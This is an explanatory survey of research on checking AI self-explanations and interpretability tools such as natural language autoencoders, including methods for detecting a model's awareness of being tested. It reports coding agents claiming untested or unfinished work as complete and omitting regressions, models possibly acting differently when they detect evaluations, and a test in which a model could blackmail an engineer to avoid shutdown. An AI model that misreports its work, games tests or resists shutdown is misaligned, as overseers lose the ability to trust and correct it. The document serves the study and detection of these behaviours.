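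If a predictor gets 74 of 100 counterfactuals right with the explanation and 62 without it, the gain is 0.74 − 0.62 = 0.12. The score without the explanation is subtracted because many counterfactuals are easy to guess from the original answer alone.

The gain is the number of predictions the explanation corrected minus the number it made wrong. The explanation may have corrected 12 and made none wrong, or corrected 20 and made 8 wrong. In the second case, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 2 to 22 percentage points, so 100 counterfactuals are too few for a precise result.

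(Researchers score descriptions of features inside a model in a similar way. Testing a claimed cause against data also starts from a prediction, but the prediction there is about the world rather than about a system that the checker can run again.)

### Explanations of yes-or-no decisions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable evidence, from tests of 18 models on 7,000 counterfactuals from seven datasets. In one task, a model is given features of a patient, such as age, blood pressure and type of chest pain, and outputs whether the patient has heart disease, with an explanation of its answer. The counterfactual is another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two of these features. Five models acted as predictors.

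Explanations from all 18 models helped. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest possible improvement, which for GPT-5.2 gives

$$\frac{0.821-0.725}{1-0.725}\approx 0.35$$

So its explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. Across the 18 models, this normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

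Any sensible explanation of an answer might help a predictor, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached that answer. As a control, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The normalised gain was 30% to 36% with a model's own explanations, depending on the family, and 28% to 33% with the substitutes. Models' own explanations were better in all five families, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of their decisions that an outsider lacks. However, about nine tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation.

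Part of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to overpredict changes in the model's answer. When the model's answer to the counterfactual was the same as before, predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. A note saying that small changes often leave the answer the same might have had some of this effect, and would be a useful further control.

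The normalised gain also varied widely between tasks. It was 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. On those dilemmas, the explanations from all the Gemma 3 models made the predictions worse.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, left all five predictors wrong. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although some of the predictors might also have been wrong without them. In one case, four men would die if the car went straight and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and explained that it does not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. Its stated principle predicts the wrong choice in the second case, whereas a rule of sparing the women fits both choices.

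### People became more confident but hardly more accurate

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 answered no. The follow-up asked the same about Oscars modified to match the pins in size, shape and weight. In explaining its first answer, GPT-4 cited the difference in shape, which suggests it would now answer yes, but also the damage the game would do to the Oscars, which suggests it would still answer no.

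With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Hong and Roth caution that the study is small, but it suggests that people may not be reliable judges of whether an explanation helped them.

Language models appeared to benefit far more from the explanations than the volunteers did. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the volunteers had to guess every time, while the models could decline to answer, which Hong and Roth counted as wrong. The next table shows the results when both models had GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and the follow-up questions included some background facts. Each cell gives the figure without the explanation, then with it.

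| Predictor | Questions it answered | Accuracy on those | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% → 95% | 89% → 86% | 60% → 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% → 97% | 85% → 86% | 82% → 83% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall accuracy rose by 22 points even though it became slightly less accurate on the questions it answered. The gain would be about 8 points if each refusal counted as half a point, which is the average score for guessing yes or no at random. GPT-4.1 gained almost nothing in this comparison because it already answered nearly every question. Across all the comparisons, explanations led GPT-4.1 to answer about 15% more of the questions, which accounts for most of its gain.

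This difference in scoring probably explains much of the gap between the people and the models. The models are also a poor substitute for people in this task, since a model's prediction matched the volunteer's only about 60% of the time.

### An explanation can help by supplying missing facts

A later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared a model's own account of its reasoning with *feature attribution*, which measures how much each part of the input affected the answer. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions, and the two questions in each pair were about the same Wikipedia passage. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to the second question in each pair. The table gives the range of gains in accuracy across the three models, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the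 model's answer exactly.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | 18 to 24 |
| A quotation of the most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| The model's justification, written after its answer | 3 to 4 |
| A fluent paraphrase of the most influential parts | About 2 |
| The single most influential word | −1 to 1 |

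For the Llama model, quoting the most influential sentence gave a gain of 17 points, compared with about 4 for a random sentence.

However, the published instructions for GPT-5-mini include the questions and the first answer but not the passage. An explanation can therefore improve GPT-5-mini's predictions by revealing what the passage contains, even if it reveals little about how the model being predicted works. For example, one follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would answer 1890. After seeing the model's reasoning, which included the fact that the passage does not mention such an office, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

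Another result suggests that shared facts account for most of the gain. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's answers, and by an average of 18 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. Comparing the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation, while giving it the passage in both cases, would show how much of the gain remains.

The missing passage may also explain why the results for step-by-step reasoning differ between these studies. Reasoning was far more useful than a short justification here, but there was little difference between the two in Hong and Roth's study with volunteers. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen models gave to users were more useful than their much longer reasoning. In those two studies, the predictor saw the same question or patient profile as the model, so there were fewer missing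 facts for longer reasoning to supply.

### Explaining unusual behaviour

Explanations helped least in a study of mistakes and other odd behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent searched models' answers to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, for anything unexpected. The agent then made various edits to the prompt and sampled the model's answers again to see which edits made a difference.

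One of these behaviours was itself a false description. Gemma 3 27B had to explain some animation code containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`randomNum(10, 2)` picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it returns a value from 2 to 11, even though its `max` parameter is 10. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 answers was wrong, which suggests that the names caused the mistakes. Another possible cause was the surrounding animation code. If that were the cause, Gemma should make fewer mistakes when the function appears alone, but it still got the range wrong 93% of the time.

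Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test explanations that two Qwen models gave of their own behaviour. Five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether an edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing it if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by at most 15. The predictors did no better with the models' explanations than with the conversation alone.

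Karvonen and colleagues then trained the Qwen models on explanations from completed investigations. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the two studies used different tasks. The control that used explanations from other models is consistent with this. If a model predicts heart disease, it can explain the prediction by listing the patient's risk factors, and most other models would list similar ones. Guessing why a model misread a function is much harder.

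### What a prediction score leaves open

A true description can have a gain of zero. "The model sometimes leaves side effects out of its summaries" may be correct, but it doesn't help a predictor identify which summaries will omit them. A more specific description will also add nothing if the predictor already expected the behaviour.

A false description can predict well on the cases a checker chooses. Suppose a model's summaries ignore everything after the first page of a report, and most reports discuss side effects near the end. If the checker only asks whether the summaries of those reports mention side effects, the false description "the model leaves out side effects but includes everything else on the later pages" will predict every answer correctly. A report that starts with its side effects would expose the error. Checkers therefore need cases in which rival descriptions lead to different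 predictions, as when the men and women changed places in the driving dilemma.

A predictor can also succeed without using the description. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of simple classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. They chose test cases so that the classifier was right on half of them. A predictor that always named the person's real occupation would therefore score 50%.

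On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% when given only the category names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's output. The classifier was wrong on half of the cases, so to score 70%, a predictor had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if it predicted every other case correctly. The predictors probably found the same cases confusing as the classifier did.

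The predictors already knew so much that the quality of the explanation made little difference. For one set of biographies, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave only words that suggest someone is not a dentist, such as "professor" and "faculty". The predictors' average accuracy was 71.2% with either method.

Researchers can make prior knowledge less useful by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 0", but this creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues tried an explanation that only revealed which occupation each label stood for, and it beat every real method even though it contained nothing about how the classifier decides.

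Poché and colleagues recommend using this kind of dummy explanation as a control, testing more cases where the system makes mistakes, and choosing tasks that the predictor cannot easily solve by itself. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also answer more questions correctly without them.

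### Claims that something never happens

Prediction scores are almost useless for checking a claim such as "the system never omits a serious side effect". If the system omits one in 1 of 200 summaries, a predictor that always predicts no omission is right 99.5% of the time, and even a perfect description could raise its accuracy by only half a percentage point. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes average behaviour and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

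A checker can instead draw cases at random and look for exceptions. If there are none, the result places a limit on how common exceptions can be. If exceptions occur at a rate $p$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

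After 300 cases without an exception, the upper bound on the exception rate is about 1%. The claim that a system never omits a serious side effect may be true, but a system that does so in 1 of every 100 summaries would still pass this test about 5% of the time. With a 1% omission rate, a hospital network that produced 10,000 summaries a day would get about 100 bad ones daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million cases without an exception.

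The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every exception and that the cases are independent. If a reviewer notices only half of the omissions, the bound doubles to about 2%. Thirty reports, each reworded ten times, provide 300 tests, but these may be worth little more than 30 independent ones, for which the bound is about 10%.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to the kind of cases in the sample. Suppose all 300 reports were short, but one in five reports in everyday use is long. The test limits omissions to about 1% for short reports and sets no limit for long ones, where the system might omit a serious side effect every time. The bound on the overall rate is then

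$$0.8\times 1\%+0.2\times 100\%\approx 21\%$$

More short reports would barely change this figure. The checker needs to sample long reports and any other kind on which the system might behave differently.

Random sampling can also miss failures that a targeted search would find, as with the chess program Leela, so it is weak evidence of how a system behaves when someone is trying to make it fail. Some models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models had detected an evaluation, which would make test cases unlike real ones even if the questions' wording were typical.

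### Running the program or reading the log

Gemma's description of `randomNum(10, 2)` implies that the function never returns 10 or 11. A checker can test this by running the function. All ten values from 2 to 11 are equally likely, so each run has a 20% chance of refuting the description, and ten runs have an 89% chance of refuting it at least once ($1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$). A fault that appears only for unusual inputs could go undetected for far more runs.

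When an agent describes its own work, much of the evidence is already in the log. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, compares each agent's final report with its recorded actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it received during development. A report counts as unsupported only if these records contradict it.

The records contradicted nine reports, all of which presented the work as complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted that it had failed or only partly finished. A checker with limited time should therefore start with the reports of success.

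Six of the nine came from tasks to build a new agent. In four of those, the agent reported that the code worked or that it had verified the code, although the relevant code had never run in its final form. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered was different from every version it had run. A reader can tell from the log that the agent had not tested the final version, but would have to run that version to find out whether it works.

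A log can also show that a broader statement is false. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that the score on two tasks had been zero in every round of testing, but its own records showed scores of 36 and 22 on one of them. It also left out four tasks on which the delivered version had become worse.

Checking only whether the agent completed its task would miss some of these errors. As *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* points out, an agent can succeed and still misdescribe what it observed, what its files contain or why its solution works. These errors also occur outside benchmarks. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), researchers who examined 20,574 coding sessions found that inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. (That is a share of the bad episodes, so the share of all sessions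 with an inaccurate report may be much lower.)

Checking a report for contradictions does not reveal what it omits. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with logs from 5,851 real coding sessions, which averaged about 61 actions each. The reports mentioned roughly one action in eleven, and a reader with only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. These figures are not error rates, because a good summary leaves out most routine steps. The reports covered about as much of the work in sessions that later needed human correction as in the others, so a user can't identify a problem session from how much its report covers.

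Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what the agent had done. Reading the log is therefore most useful when the agent changed course.

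## How can a description of a model's internal state be tested?

Researchers can test a description of a model's internal state only indirectly, because they have no known correct description to compare it with. They can test whether the description predicts when part of the model becomes active, or whether it contains enough information to rebuild the state. A description can pass both tests and still be wrong about what the state does. To test that, researchers have to change the state and observe the output, and the result often fits more than one description.

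A model's activation at one point in a text is a long list of numbers. Researchers can record it, but nobody has a key to what the numbers mean. Suppose a model reads the back-pain trial and writes "The drug relieves pain", and a tool describes its activation at that moment as "knows the drug failed in severe pain and is leaving this out". The trial report can't show whether the description is true, because the description is about the model. Running the model on other reports would show how often it leaves out such results, but not whether it had registered this one.

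### Descriptions of single features

Researchers often split activations into simpler parts before describing them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding together a few patterns, called *features*, from a large set. Each feature has a strength at every word of a text, usually zero. A language model then reads passages where a feature is strong and writes a description of it, such as "side effects of drugs".

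In *simulation scoring*, another language model uses the description to predict the feature's strength at each word of a new text. The score is the correlation between the actual strengths $a_i$ and the predicted strengths $p_i$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\ \sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. Here are invented strengths for one feature, with predictions from two descriptions of it.

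| | caused | nausea | in | nine | patients | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual strength | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Predicted from "side effects of drugs" | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Predicted from "medicine" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.67 |

In *detection scoring*, the second model only decides whether each passage activates the feature. The score is an AUC, which measures how well these decisions separate passages where the feature is strongest from passages picked at random. A description that is too broad can score well. For a feature that activates on passages about side effects, "medicine" would score almost as well as "side effects", because most random passages have nothing to do with medicine.

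Both scores are based on known answers, because researchers know when the feature is active, but researchers don't know what the feature does. A feature that is strongly active near text about side effects might lead the model to mention them or to leave them out, and the description "side effects of drugs" would score the same either way.

Researchers can test whether an internal state contributes to a model's answer by changing that state and observing the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played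 no part in the original answer, the swap should not have had this effect.

The features in this experiment came from a substitute network that imitates Haiku, although the changed answer came from Haiku itself. Each prompt also took a lot of human work, and a large model has millions of features, so researchers rely heavily on the scores that take less work.

### Scores that change with the sample

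Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) that the scores that take less compute depend heavily on choices unrelated to the feature. In each experiment, they scored about 250 features from two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and they changed one part of the procedure at a time. Besides simulation and detection, they tested *fuzzing*, in which a model judges whether marked words activate the feature, and *purity*, which measures whether the feature is strongest in the texts that match its description.

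They measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. They regard 0.75 as good and anything below 0.5 as poor. The table shows the results for Apertus-8B. (An estimated ICC can fall slightly below 0.)

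| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| The random sample of examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| The model that writes the description | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| The wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Some of the variation between collections is legitimate, because a feature that responds to computer code may score differently on Wikipedia. But a new random sample from the same collection should make little difference, and for simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the sample accounted for 59% of the variance, while the type of sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. Researchers often use these scores to compare types of autoencoder, but across both models and all four scores, the type mattered less than the choices in the procedure combined.

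The mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of text. But on three of the four scores, the ten highest-scoring features in one random sample overlapped with the ten highest in another no more than expected by chance. A high average may therefore mean that the descriptions are good overall, but a single feature's score is weak evidence of whether its description is right.

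A checker could average over several samples. If one sample has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ samples has reliability

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Detection would need about 14 samples on Pythia-160M and about 40 on Apertus-8B to reach 0.75. That would make the score stable, but the study did not test whether a stable score identifies correct descriptions.

### From activation to text and back

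A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes a whole activation in ordinary English instead of labelling features one by one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language introduction, presents it as a round trip with these steps:

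1. Researchers record an activation at one token, usually in a layer about two thirds of the way through the model they are studying.
2. The *verbalizer*, a copy of that model, receives the activation in place of a word and writes an explanation of four or five short passages. It does not see the text that produced the activation.
3. The *reconstructor*, a copy that keeps only the layers up to the chosen one, reads the explanation and produces a new list of numbers.
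4. The training procedure compares the two lists. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared difference and rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a small difference.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average of all activations. An FVE of 0.7 means the error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always output the average. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

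Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation of the model's internal state at the end of that line referred repeatedly to a rabbit, and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". The explanations also included made-up context, such as an introductory sentence that was not in the prompt.

The training objective doesn't require explanations to be true or even readable. When the verbalizer started as a plain copy of the model, it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and guess what a language model would be thinking at the end of each one. They first trained both parts of the NLA on these guesses, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then trained for reconstruction, with a penalty for drifting too far from the initial style. The explanations sound like thoughts partly because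 Claude wrote the first examples that way.

The verbalizer could still have learned a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the explanations' ordinary meaning.

### False statements about the text

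An explanation of a model's internal state often contains claims about the text the model was reading, and a checker can compare these with the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract such claims from explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and judge each one. The text supported about 64% of the claims about themes, compared with 28% of those about named people, places or works and 24% of those about other details. One explanation was right that the text was about Korean historical records, but it also named a particular source that the text did not mention.

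Some of this gap is expected because vaguer claims are more likely to be true, whoever makes them. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the verbalizer reads themes from the activation and guesses the details.

The researchers also produced explanations for the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim in the final explanation was more likely to be true if it had appeared in earlier ones. This consistency test can miss an error that the verbalizer repeats, and such repetition is likely because neighbouring activations come from the same text.

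The reconstructor offers another check, because deleting a claim that reflects the activation from the explanation should make the reconstruction worse. Deleting true claims did increase the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones. But among false claims, deleting those related to the text also increased the error more than deleting unrelated ones, and both trends were noisy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any one claim.

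If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones do, training for reconstruction should gradually remove the false ones. Instead, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

A false detail in an explanation can help a reconstructor because it is close to the truth. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave three wrong versions of his real name: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The last two resemble "Grizzell" enough that they could help a reconstructor.

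### How much does reconstruction depend on one claim?

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this on an NLA that Anthropic released for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The test replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. The explanations as a whole scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05, and 4.2% by more than 0.02.

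These percentages are lower bounds. In a control, the method detected only 28% of the topics that the activation was known to contain. If it missed specific claims equally often, the true figure would be about 8% rather than 2.1%, which is still low. The reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depends much more on the overall content than on any one fact.

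The verbalizer and reconstructor may also develop private codes in some settings. In all five runs on artificial texts whose content Dingeto knew exactly, they developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer mostly ignored this wording, so a second, independently trained reconstructor is a useful test. Paraphrasing may not expose a code that uses whole ideas instead of particular words.

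### Later attempts to reduce the errors

Lek and colleagues repeated the NLA training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B. Unlike Anthropic's researchers, they found that false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. A language model classified 78% to 84% of the final claims as unsupported or contradicted by the text. For four NLAs that Anthropic had released, the figure was 76% to 93%.

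Some of the disagreement may come from the models, the judge and the measure, which counts a claim as unsupported even if the text just doesn't mention it. Given only an explanation, the judge picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. So an explanation can be good evidence about the text even when most of its individual claims are not.

Lek and colleagues argue that the usual reward ignores some true information. For activations scaled to length 1, the lowest possible average error is

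$$2-2\|\mu\|$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right with equal probability. The average is zero and the error is 2. A true explanation that says "left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but the average is still zero and the error is still 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for it.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and measures how much the explanation helps it remove the noise. In the example, "left or right" now helps, because if the noisy activation could be pointing right or up, the explanation rules out up. The next table compares the two methods.

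| Model | Unsupported claims, usual NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Questions about the text answered correctly, usual NLA | Questions answered correctly, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 61% | 84% | 84% |
| Apertus 8B | 81% | 73% | 78% | 78% |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims without losing much information, but most of its claims still had no support in the text.

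Lek and colleagues note that NLAs whose training starts from different guesses can reconstruct activations about equally well even though their explanations differ in plausibility. On Qwen2.5-7B, an NLA that started from deliberately false descriptions reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from ordinary guesses. A judge rated 0.7% of the first NLA's claims as plausible, and 7.6% of the second's. The second NLA had started at 21%, so training for reconstruction made it less accurate.

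Training removed statements that were useless for reconstruction. When every initial guess ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, that sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 training steps. These results come from one small, older model and a small set of training texts. The deliberately false descriptions also usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the reconstruction.

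A more direct approach is to reward accurate details. On Qwen 3.6-27B, one version of the reward also included the share of names and numbers in an explanation that appear in the source text. That share rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42, well below Anthropic's figures. However, the reward only checks for exact matches. An explanation with the false claim that 36 patients improved on the placebo would pass, because the number 36 appears in the trial report.

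Dingeto instead tried two ways of rewarding claims that the reconstruction depends on. Both raised the reward, but the separate audit of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbalizer had mostly learned to rearrange its sentences so that the scoring method counted them differently.

### From the text to the model's thinking

These checks all concern claims about the text, which the user can already read. The user wants to use an NLA to learn what the model was thinking, for example whether it suspected a test or planned to deceive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their analysis of false claims does not cover claims about the model's thinking.

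Šekrst and Geld explain why a good reconstruction doesn't show that an explanation is true. They imagine an explanation that makes two claims about a state, that it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the state. If so, the reconstructor can rebuild the state whether the second claim is true, missing or replaced by the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Even if the wording of the second claim does affect the reconstruction, the score measures how close the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, not whether the claim is true.

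They suggest using the error rate for claims about the text as a minimum for claims about the model's thinking. That is a sensible warning, but the error rate for claims about thinking could be lower as well as higher, and nobody has measured it. A claim such as "the model suspects a test" is closer to a theme than to a detail, and claims about themes were right more often.

The verbalizer might also draw conclusions that the model never drew. Suppose an activation encodes only that the text is about an engineer, an affair and a threat of replacement. A capable verbalizer could recognise this as a typical safety test and write that the model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but speculate that it is smaller because the verbalizer sees only one activation rather than the whole conversation.

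Some standard tests of activation descriptions can't show whether a description contains information beyond the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) showed that a model given only the input text can do as well on some tasks as one given the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a model with the full text would score highly on their tests of informativeness, and they use those tests only to compare NLAs with one another.

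### Testing for suspicion of a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call a model's belief that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. Since nobody can observe this belief, they changed conditions that should affect it and checked whether the NLA's output changed in the expected direction.

In one test, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model could use the affair to blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to do so and wrote nothing about being tested, but an NLA explanation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

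To measure awareness, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts, and a grader read the explanation at each token. A transcript counted as aware if the grader flagged at least one explanation. Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 97%.

| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test transcripts instead of real use | More awareness | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, compared with 4% in real coding sessions |
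| Push the activations towards or away from the idea of being tested | More or less awareness | Moved as expected on all six tests |
| Rewrite the test prompts to be more realistic | Less awareness | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, but several differences were within the noise |

On 7 of the 10 tests in the first row, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect awareness that a model does not express.

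The direction of the changes supports this, but the percentages have no absolute meaning. The researchers warn that a measured awareness of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The figure also depends on the number of tokens. If 1% of explanations mention a test and they are independent, the chance of at least one mention among 50 is

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 0.39$$

With only ten tokens, it would be about 10%. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly mentioned a test, probably because the sample of tokens missed the relevant sentences. Explanations at tokens next to those sentences did not mention a test either.

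The comparison with real use also has a small sample. The 4% figure is 2 of 50 coding sessions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A test result just above 5% is therefore weak evidence of a difference. Both flagged sessions were about designing tests, so the explanation may have reflected the topic of the text rather than any suspicion.

Šekrst and Geld raise the same objection to all three results. An activation that represents an artificial-looking prompt, or the format of a well-known benchmark, would change in the same direction as one that represents a belief about being tested. Some of the explanations counted as aware showed little more than recognition of a format, such as "Consistent with swebench task format" (SWE-bench is a set of programming problems).

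The steering experiment has a similar weakness. The researchers found the direction by comparing activations from a prompt that mentioned testing with those from a matched prompt that did not. Adding this direction may only add the topic of testing to the activation, and the verbalizer then reports that topic. A better test would vary the prompt's format separately from the model's belief that it is being tested, for example by using oddly formatted prompts from real users and realistic prompts that tell the model it is in a test. If the measure followed the format in both cases, it would not be measuring the belief.

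### Confirmation by other methods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat NLA explanations as hypotheses and test them in other ways. One way is to edit the explanation. For the rhyme about the carrot, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere. They passed both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the results, and added it to the model's activation $h$ with an adjustable strength $\alpha$:

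$$h\ \rightarrow\ h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", but it switched cleanly to a mouse rhyme only about half the time. The edit might also have worked by making the word "mouse" more likely in general, in which case the result would not show that the model had planned a rhyme.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation, without adding any number or the word "odd". Steering the model with the difference between the two versions made odd numbers much more common, while a random change of the same kind had less effect. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that the NLA had captured the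 model's belief about the reward.

Šekrst and Geld think a weaker reading is also possible, in which the edited activation acts like an instruction that even numbers are penalised. The model would respond to such an instruction whatever the original state was. The experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but that state could be a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain kind of answer. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

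*Attribution graphs*, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output, confirmed another explanation. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" from before the calculator ran contributed more to the answer than a feature for "ends in 92" from the calculator's result.

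In a third case, training data provided the evidence. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched languages, which led researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They then found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

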